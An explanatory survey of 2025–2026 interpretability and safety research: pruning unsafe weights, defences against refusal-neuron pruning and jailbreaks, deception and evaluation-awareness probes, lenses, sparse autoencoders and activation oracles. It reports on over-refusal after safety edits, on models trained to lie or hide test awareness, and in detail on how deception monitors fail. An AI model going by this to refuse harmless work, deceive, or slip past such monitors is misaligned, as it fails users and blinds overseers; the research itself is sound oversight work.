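If a small set of weights contributes to unsafe answers, a developer could permanently remove it from the product. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on several Mistral models in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. The title refers to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do a task by themselves. Their method compares how strongly each weight contributes to a model's unsafe and safe answers, and needs no gradients. It prunes one component at a time and re-scores the model after each step, until it has removed about 3% of the weights.

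| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality of answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, quantised to 8 bits | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (about 23 billion parameters) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
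| LLaVA, language part pruned | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

After pruning, Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the harmless requests, which makes it hard to accept Si and colleagues' description of the loss of usefulness as minimal. The requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, but a developer should still measure it on real requests before using such a model. A system prompt telling the model to put safety first reduced unsafe answers further than pruning did, to zero, with slightly higher answer quality (7.33), but it raised refusals of harmless requests to 59.7% and made answers slower.

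The method needs little compute. A fast version took under eight minutes and 18 gigabytes of GPU memory for Mistral-7B, and gave nearly the same results as the slower search used for the table. Removing the weights step by step was important, because removing 3% of them at once cut the quality score to 2.70. The repaired model also resisted four kinds of jailbreak better, with the success rate of the most effective one falling from 54.0% to 21.8%.

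It is less clear that the method removes "unsafe tickets", as the paper's title suggests. After pruning, the model gave lower probabilities to the first words of unsafe answers and higher ones to typical refusals. This is also consistent with a model that can still produce harmful content but refuses more readily. Testing the repaired model with its refusals disabled, as Orgad and colleagues did, would help to show whether pruning removed that ability or only made the model refuse more.

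### Training against dependence on a few weights

Other researchers leave the weights in place and train the model so that its refusals no longer depend on a few of them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) temporarily disable the neurons most closely linked to refusals, a few at a time, while training the model to prefer safe answers. The model has to rely on other neurons to keep refusing. The researchers restore the disabled neurons at the end, so the finished model has both the old refusal mechanism and the new one.

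They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters against an attack that prunes neurons linked to refusals, and repeated the search for those neurons in the retrained model. The harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33. It rose to at most 0.39 when the attacker could prune three times as many neurons. The models also became more resistant to ten kinds of jailbreak prompt that involve no access to the weights, although the training had included none of them. For Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of these prompts fell from 48% to 18%.

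For Gemma-2-2B, about 40% of the benefit came from the additional safety training alone, and the rest depended on disabling the neurons linked to refusals. Training without disabling any neurons lowered the pruning attack's score from 0.71 to 0.52. Training with random neurons disabled lowered it to 0.50, and training with the neurons linked to refusals disabled lowered it to 0.23.

The unwanted side effects were small on the tests used. None of the four models lost more than 4 points on any of five general benchmarks, and all gained at least 9 points on a test of truthfulness. Refusals of harmless requests changed by at most 4 points, but this was measured on only 100 questions, and the training data included other questions from the same benchmark.

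*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but guards against over-refusal differently. It disables the selected neurons only while the model trains on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the whole model is active and learns to match the answers of an unchanged copy of itself. The training needs only about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

Before the training, pruning attacks succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 harmful requests across ten model configurations. Afterwards they succeeded on 1 to 44, even though the attacker searched again for the relevant neurons in the retrained model. Heavier pruning did not help the attacker in the model that Ying and colleagues examined most closely, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they removed 10% of the neurons from the retrained version, it produced no valid answers. The models mostly kept their general ability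 after the training, with the largest losses in Gemma models.

These results suggest that models depend on a few neurons because of how developers train them, and that further training can reduce this dependence. The results don't establish how widely the new mechanism is spread. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko note that they didn't measure this directly because methods for finding the relevant neurons are imperfect. Neither defence accounts for attackers who fine-tune the model, which anyone with the weights can do.

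## Probes: reading a property from activations

Developers use probes to look for signs of a behaviour in a model's activations without changing the model, whereas pruning experiments change it to find out what the behaviour depends on. Most probes are linear and add very little computation because they use values the model already computes. Developers can therefore run one on every request, which makes probes attractive for detecting deception or evaluation awareness that does not show in the model's text.

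### How to make a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a typical procedure to train probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B. They first made pairs of examples that differed in the property being probed and as little else as possible. Each pair used one of 306 true facts, and the system prompt called the assistant honest in one example and deceptive in the other. In both, the assistant's reply began to state the fact but stopped five words before the end, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

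They then recorded the residual stream at the tokens of the unfinished fact. They left out the system prompt because a probe could simply detect the word "deceptive" there. Each layer gives a different vector, so they trained trial probes at every layer on some of the examples, scored them on the rest, and chose layer 12 of 32.

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a score:

w · h + b

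Here w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. Logistic regression adjusts both to separate the two classes as well as possible. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation without the property from the average with it:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (2, 3) for deceptive examples and (0, 1) for honest ones. Then w is (2, 2), and setting b to −6 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new activation of (1, 3) scores 2 + 6 − 6 = 2, which is on the deceptive side.

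An answer has many tokens, so the developer also has to choose which ones to use, depending on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio also built probes for sycophancy, using replies that either repeated a user's false claim or corrected it. These replies differed mainly in their final words, and the last token worked best. Probes that used every token did better at recognising high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread through the text.

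The last step is to test the probe on data from another source. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so many different directions can perfectly separate a few hundred training examples, and most of these directions may have nothing to do with deception. In a strict version of this test, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes probes trained on models that were told to lie and scores them, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie.

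### Ranking, thresholds and rare events

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to give higher scores to examples without the property.

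AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers. To act on the scores, a developer needs a threshold, and a common choice is the score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. An error in setting the threshold can change the measured detection rate substantially. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

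Even an excellent probe gives mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers, flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if a share r of answers is deceptive, and the probe catches a share t of these and flags a share f of the honest ones, the proportion of correct alarms is

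rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

If one answer in ten were deceptive, 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. If one in a thousand were deceptive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. On ordinary traffic, an alarm is therefore a reason to run a slower, more accurate check, and seldom a reason to block an answer.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

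A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers have tried to read this recognition from activations. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested probes and the models themselves on the same 400 items, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Manek built each probe as a difference of means over 203 pairs of other prompts, scored the 400 items at every layer, and reported the best layer. Manek also asked each model directly whether an item came from "evaluation" or "deployment".

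| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC, best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
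| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

Chance is 0.5 for both measures. The probe scored higher in 10 of the 11 models, and several models with a strong internal signal did no better than chance when asked. Neither measure rose steadily with model size. The gap was largest in the smallest Llama model, but that model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items.

Some of the gap comes from the way Manek measured the two. AUROC needs no threshold, but a one-word answer has one built in. A model that answers "deployment" for nearly every item gets about half of them right, even if it consistently gives "evaluation" a higher probability on real tests than on deployment items. Developers who can read token probabilities could make a fairer comparison by ranking the items by the probability of "evaluation" and computing an AUROC for the one-word answer too.

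Choosing the best layer using the test items also inflates the probe's score. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) estimates this inflation by shuffling the labels within Manek's training pairs, which makes the resulting directions unrelated to evaluation, and again picking the best layer. In four of the Qwen models, the shuffled-label probes' distance from chance was 70–116% of that of Manek's probes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Manek's probe scored 0.190 above chance, while the shuffled-label probes averaged 0.203 or 0.220 above chance, depending on the prompt format.

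Manek's main claim was that the best layer to probe comes earlier in larger Qwen and Gemma models. Noël found that resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the network, and in one case across 83% of it. The data therefore cannot show whether the best layer's depth changes with model size.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines what models mention unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built probes for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using just 16 pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt mentions a real user and the other mentions an AI evaluator. At its best layer, every probe separated questions in the MASK honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer.

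The models rarely expressed awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions, and another model judged how clearly each answer showed this awareness. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers showed none. The probe also failed to predict which answers would show some. The strongest rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was 0.188, and in four of the six models the probe's peak correlation was lower than that of random directions.

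This weak correlation is less surprising given that the probe had learned to distinguish tests from conversations, and all 1,000 questions came from a test. The ratings also depended on the judge's instructions. A second judge with a vaguer scale found awareness in 57–67% of answers from the Olmo models trained beyond pretraining, compared with 3–6% for the first judge. In a sample of answers that only the second judge rated highly, nearly all were about playing an assigned role and did not mention a test.

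A model's answers therefore don't always reflect what a probe finds in its activations. Some models can't correctly label a test when asked, even though a probe partly separates tests from ordinary use. Models that can be probed successfully also hardly ever mention testing unprompted, so developers shouldn't treat silence as evidence that a model has failed to recognise a test. But the probes in these studies can't identify which answers that recognition changed.

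### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Deception probes do very well on lies like those they were trained on. On held-out facts, three of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. The best still scored 0.992 on a second dataset where, as in training, honest and deceptive examples differ only in the system prompt. On a third dataset, where characters have a reason to lie and the answers also differ, no probe scored above 0.706. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.964 on that dataset, so model size may explain part of the drop.

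Cooney and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested the effect of capability more widely, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They told the models to lie about trivia questions that they could answer correctly. Four detectors all tended to work better on more capable models:

- a probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, which averages its score over the answer
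- a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations when the model answers yes or no to that question
- a classifier based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions
- a judge model that reads the written reasoning and the answer.

The results were much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One assumes that every user is a woman and uses feminine word forms in French translations, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's reasoning showed that it believed the opposite. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

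| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer about three times in four, but its threshold, set on ordinary text, no longer fell between the two groups' scores. A developer could choose a better threshold using some labelled lies, but without them the probe would be almost useless despite its AUROC.

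Cooney and colleagues also produced the same lies about gender with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. The first probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so they probably fail on this type of lie however it is produced. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it. On the fine-tuned models, the judge did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning it was given.

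Another problem with model organisms is that a model trained to make a false statement may believe it or repeat it by reflex, leaving no lie for a probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. Some past failures of deception probes may therefore be due to flaws in the tests.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, collects 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this part for Llama-3.3-70B, meaning that it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A similar probe at the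 middle layer ranked the answers well but caught no lies at the benchmark's 1% threshold.

A high AUROC on this dataset can also be misleading. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They had built directions from the difference in activations between a model playing deceptive characters and the same model playing honest ones. Over the whole benchmark, the best of these directions separated lies from honest answers better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models. On the identical denials from Llama, the directions did no better than random ones at the middle layer.

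Another direction did better on the denials. Al Zami and colleagues built it using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It seems to measure whether the model knows the answer, so it would help little with lies about anything else.

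When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, fewer than 5% of the best detector's alarms would be right. False alarms were also a problem for probes in an auditing game about sandbagging. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

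### Carrying a probe to another model

A developer who switches to a new model normally has to collect labels and retrain every probe, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors of the same length, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that probes copied directly between the two models did no better than chance.

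Their solution is to describe each example by its distance from a fixed set of 300 or 600 other examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors. For a new example x, the software computes the angle between its activations and those of each anchor aₖ:

rₖ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aₖ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aₖ)‖) )

where g joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, so nobody has to match the layers of one model to those of another. A request for a bomb recipe might be 20° from an anchor about weapons and 80° from one about gardening. If two models arrange examples in similar ways, the angles will be similar in both, even though the activations are not. A probe trained on one model's angles can then work on the other's, without any new labels.

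Bakker and Louizos measured how much of a probe's AUROC above 0.5 remained after transfer. For probes that predict whether a safety classifier will call an answer unsafe, the average was 85%. On one of the two safety datasets, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. For probes that predict from the first 128 tokens whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct, 88% remained. Transfer also worked from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. On multiple-choice questions, the transferred probe scored 0.948 on the larger model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on it. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

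Some transfers failed completely. The mathematics probe scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe failed to detect. Some safety results on newer models were also poor, with AUROCs as low as 0.575, but these are very uncertain because the newer models gave unsafe answers only 1–5% of the time on that dataset, or about 2 to 10 times in a test set of 200.

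A transferred probe still produces scores when it has failed, so a developer needs some labelled examples from the new model to check it. These should include enough ordinary answers to measure false alarms, since Bakker and Louizos found larger performance losses at a fixed 10% false-alarm rate than AUROC suggested. They did not test probes for deception or evaluation awareness. Their method may also help developers who fine-tune or quantise a model they already use, because the anchored safety probes degraded less than ordinary ones after both changes.

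### What a successful probe does not show

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. For example, activations may record which language a request is in, even though refusals do not depend on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model used a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, a method called "amnesic probing". They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

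Bajwa and Poesio found a similar mismatch for deception. Their best detector on new data used logistic regression, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations had more effect on the model's judgement of whether a text was deceptive than adding the logistic regression direction did. Neither direction had much effect on how deceptive the model's own replies were.

A probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the property, such as topic, style or format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. When real users' requests were rewritten in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in formal academic language had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

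She then trained a second probe on data in which tests and ordinary requests each appeared in both formats. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests and detected all the conversational test items, none of which the first probe had detected. The second probe may still rely on a shortcut, because the examples used to train and evaluate it came from the same four collections, and it could have learned to recognise the collections.

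Noël found the same weakness in the 400 items that Manek used. A classifier that only counted words separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993, using cues such as "choice" in the tests and "write" in the ordinary requests. A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond word choice, although this does not prove that the probes relied on such words.

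A probe's results also depend on the wording of its training prompts. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting ordinary use, which gave 36 probes for the same property. Across four Qwen models, 21 of the probes tended to score higher on larger models and 15 tended to score lower, so a researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either trend. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine wordings, even on favourable assumptions.

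Each alternative explanation for a good score has its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model does not use the information | Remove the direction from the activations, or add more of it, and check whether behaviour changes more than with a random direction |
| Almost any direction would separate the test data | Score random directions on the same data |
| The method finds a pattern even in noise, for example by picking the best layer | Shuffle the training labels, rebuild the probe and pick the best layer in the same way |
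| The words alone give the answer away | Train a classifier on the text only, and compare examples with identical wording |
| The probe detects format, topic or style | Use data in which these vary independently of the property, and test on a new source |
| The result depends on one choice of training prompt | Build the probe from several wordings and report every score |
| The probe detects something in a fine-tuned model's text, not in its internal state | Run the original model on the same text and check whether the probe separates the examples there too |

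## Translating activations into words and features

A probe detects only the property its developer chose in advance. A developer who never suspects that an assistant favours one brand won't build a probe for it. Other methods translate activations into words, labelled features or whole sentences, which may include something nobody thought to look for. Their output is harder to check than a probe's, because the developer usually has no labelled examples to score it against.

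The prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" is useful for comparing these methods. A model needs the concept of a spider to continue it with "eight legs", but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer:

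scores = W_U · norm(h)

where h is the residual stream after the chosen layer. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training and very little computation.

*J-Space* (2026) reports results for the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. From layer 15, the top tokens are at first plausible but uninformative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

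The logit lens gives poor results on early layers because they store information in a different form from the one the output matrix uses. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the output matrix used the first as the score for "been" and the second as the score for "spider". If an early layer stores the idea of a spider in the first number, an activation of (5, 1) gives "been" a score of 5 and "spider" a score of 1. Later layers may move the 5 to the second position, but the logit lens skips those layers.

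Two refinements try to correct for the skipped layers. The tuned lens learns a linear map and an offset for each layer to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Barez and colleagues point out that this training can make the lens skip the intermediate steps that a developer wants to see. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, instead multiplies h by a matrix J before applying the output matrix. J is the average effect, over many unrelated texts, of a small change at that layer on the final residual stream at the same or later positions. On the spider prompt, this lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed it.

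The Jacobian lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of a model, and it may not work on every model. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did far worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, a small, old model, even after tuning. All three lenses also return single tokens, so if a lens shows "photo", the developer can't tell whether the model is representing photographs or the start of "photoperiodism".

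### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept as a direction spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

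f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and multiplies the count by a penalty λ.

Suppose, for example, that x is (3.1, 4.0) and the dictionary contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild x exactly, with strengths of 3.1 and 4.0. The third alone, with a strength of 5, gives (3, 4), a squared error of 0.01. If the penalty λ is 0.1 for each feature used, the exact version has a loss of 0.2 and the approximate one a loss of 0.11, so training favours the shorter but slightly less accurate description.

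The count of active features has no useful gradient, so researchers need another way to keep it low. Early autoencoders penalised the sum of feature strengths, which also made the strengths of real features too small. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature instead, and the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token.

For the spider prompt, a developer would run Gemma 3 4B, take the activations from one layer at the last token, and pass them through the encoder for that layer. The output is a list of numbered features. The following one is invented, but has the typical form:

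| Feature number | Strength | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10482 | 31 | Spiders and webs |
| 3077 | 12 | Body parts of animals |
| 15910 | 9 | Statements presented as facts |

Unlike the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder can represent ideas that have no single-word name, such as the third one here. But training produces only the numbers and directions, and the labels are added later by a separate process that can get them wrong.

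### How features get their labels

Software usually labels a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and prompting a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the label, McDougall and colleagues give a model the label and a shuffled set of texts and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. They found that features that are active less often tend to score better.

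A label can pass this test and still be misleading. If a feature responds only to spiders but is labeled "animals", the label will do well whenever the other texts in the set rarely mention animals. The test also doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's answers. A developer can find that out only by changing the feature.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which the features themselves can be unreliable:

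- **Absorption:** a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words starting with S may miss "short" because another feature responds to that particular word. A developer using the first feature as a detector would get unexplained misses.
- **Splitting:** a feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might usefully split into investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into features that respond only to the spelling.
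- **Instability:** two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features are the most stable, and rare ones vary the most.

Instability is a particular problem for a developer looking for unexpected features, because they are likely to be rare. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur would help, but it multiplies the compute needed for training.

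### Which models have public dictionaries

A dictionary fits one location in one model, so developers mostly depend on those that others have published. McDougall and colleagues cover every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Qwen team covers every layer of seven of its own models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list further ones on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features with their labels and example texts. The main public collections as of late 2026 are:

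| Models | Layers covered | Versions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion parameters) | All | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 30 billion) | All | Base |
| Qwen3.5 (2, 9 and 35 billion) | All | Base |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | All | Instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3 (14 and 32 billion), Olmo 3 (32 billion) | One middle layer | One version of each |
| Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B | All, except in the largest Gemma 2 | Mostly base |

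Individual researchers publish other collections, often with a narrower purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, for example, covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model but was trained only on text about coding. None of these collections covers the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A developer who fine-tunes a model has to check whether the public dictionary still fits by measuring its reconstruction error on the new model's activations. It often fits reasonably well. McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for instruction-tuned models by taking the base models' dictionaries and training them further on the instruction-tuned models' answers to real users' prompts. A developer can likewise train a dictionary further on text from the product. The developer also has to recheck the old labels, since a feature may respond to different texts after fine-tuning.

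If no dictionary exists, the developer has to train one. Alibaba Cloud reports that the Qwen team used 500 million tokens of pretraining data, which outside developers can't access. Size is also an obstacle. For Qwen3-8B, each layer's dictionary has 65,536 features of 4,096 numbers each, so its encoder and decoder together have about 537 million weights. Dictionaries for all 36 layers have about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself. Most developers would do better to train dictionaries for only one or two middle layers.

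### Reconstruction error and random baselines

The most basic measure of an autoencoder is how much of the activation it fails to reconstruct. McDougall and colleagues report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If the two errors are 20 and 100, the fraction is 0.2. They also replace the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

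The second measure can reveal large losses. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they passed the activations through it, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. A developer who reads only the features may therefore miss information that the model uses, and the list of features doesn't show what is missing.

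Low reconstruction error doesn't establish that the features are meaningful either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the pattern of active features stayed random. The random versions scored nearly as well:

| Test | Random version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
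| How well labels describe features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a similar problem in transformers with random weights. Autoencoders trained on these models can get label scores close to those for trained models. This is plausible because even a random network passes on information about which words are in its input, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label.

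These results cast more doubt on the tests than on the autoencoders. A good dictionary and a poor one can get nearly the same score, so a developer can't take a high published score as evidence that a dictionary shows how the model works. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in comparisons with simple probes. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well each detected known concepts under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found in 2025 that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team explains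 in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has since given fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, although it still publishes them for others to use.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that they are useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that the negative results concern acting on known ones. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes for concepts a developer has already identified and autoencoders for exploration. Comparisons with probes can't refute this argument, because someone must name a concept before a probe can be trained to detect it.

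*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that sometimes mixed Chinese into its answers to English prompts. The Qwen team ranked the features by their strength on one of these answers and found a highly active feature for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer. This diagnosis is helpful, but anyone reading the answer could already see the Chinese, so the example doesn't show that the method can find a problem nobody has noticed.

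Developers can reasonably use features for exploration if they treat them as suggestions. When a surprising feature turns up, they can write test prompts and train a probe for the behaviour it suggests. A false lead then wastes some time but does little harm. It is harder to defend reporting that a model has no hidden problems because no worrying feature appeared. The relevant feature may be missing from the dictionary, split into several features or mislabelled as harmless.

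### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It gives the developer a sentence instead of a list of tokens or features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

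A query contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. For the spider prompt, with one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, it might be:

Layer 17: ? ? ? ? ? ? ? ? What animal is this text about?

The software adds one activation vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by the length of v and multiplying by the length of h gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there. The oracle then writes its answer like any language model, and here it might write "A spider". (This exchange is invented, since Karvonen and colleagues did not use the prompt.)

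The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone it set for the assistant. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, about 600,000, it predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training took 10 hours on one high-end GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

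A developer can ask an oracle about anything, including evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" Oracles may favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers ask the question in both orders, compare the logits for "evaluation" and "deployment", and average the results.

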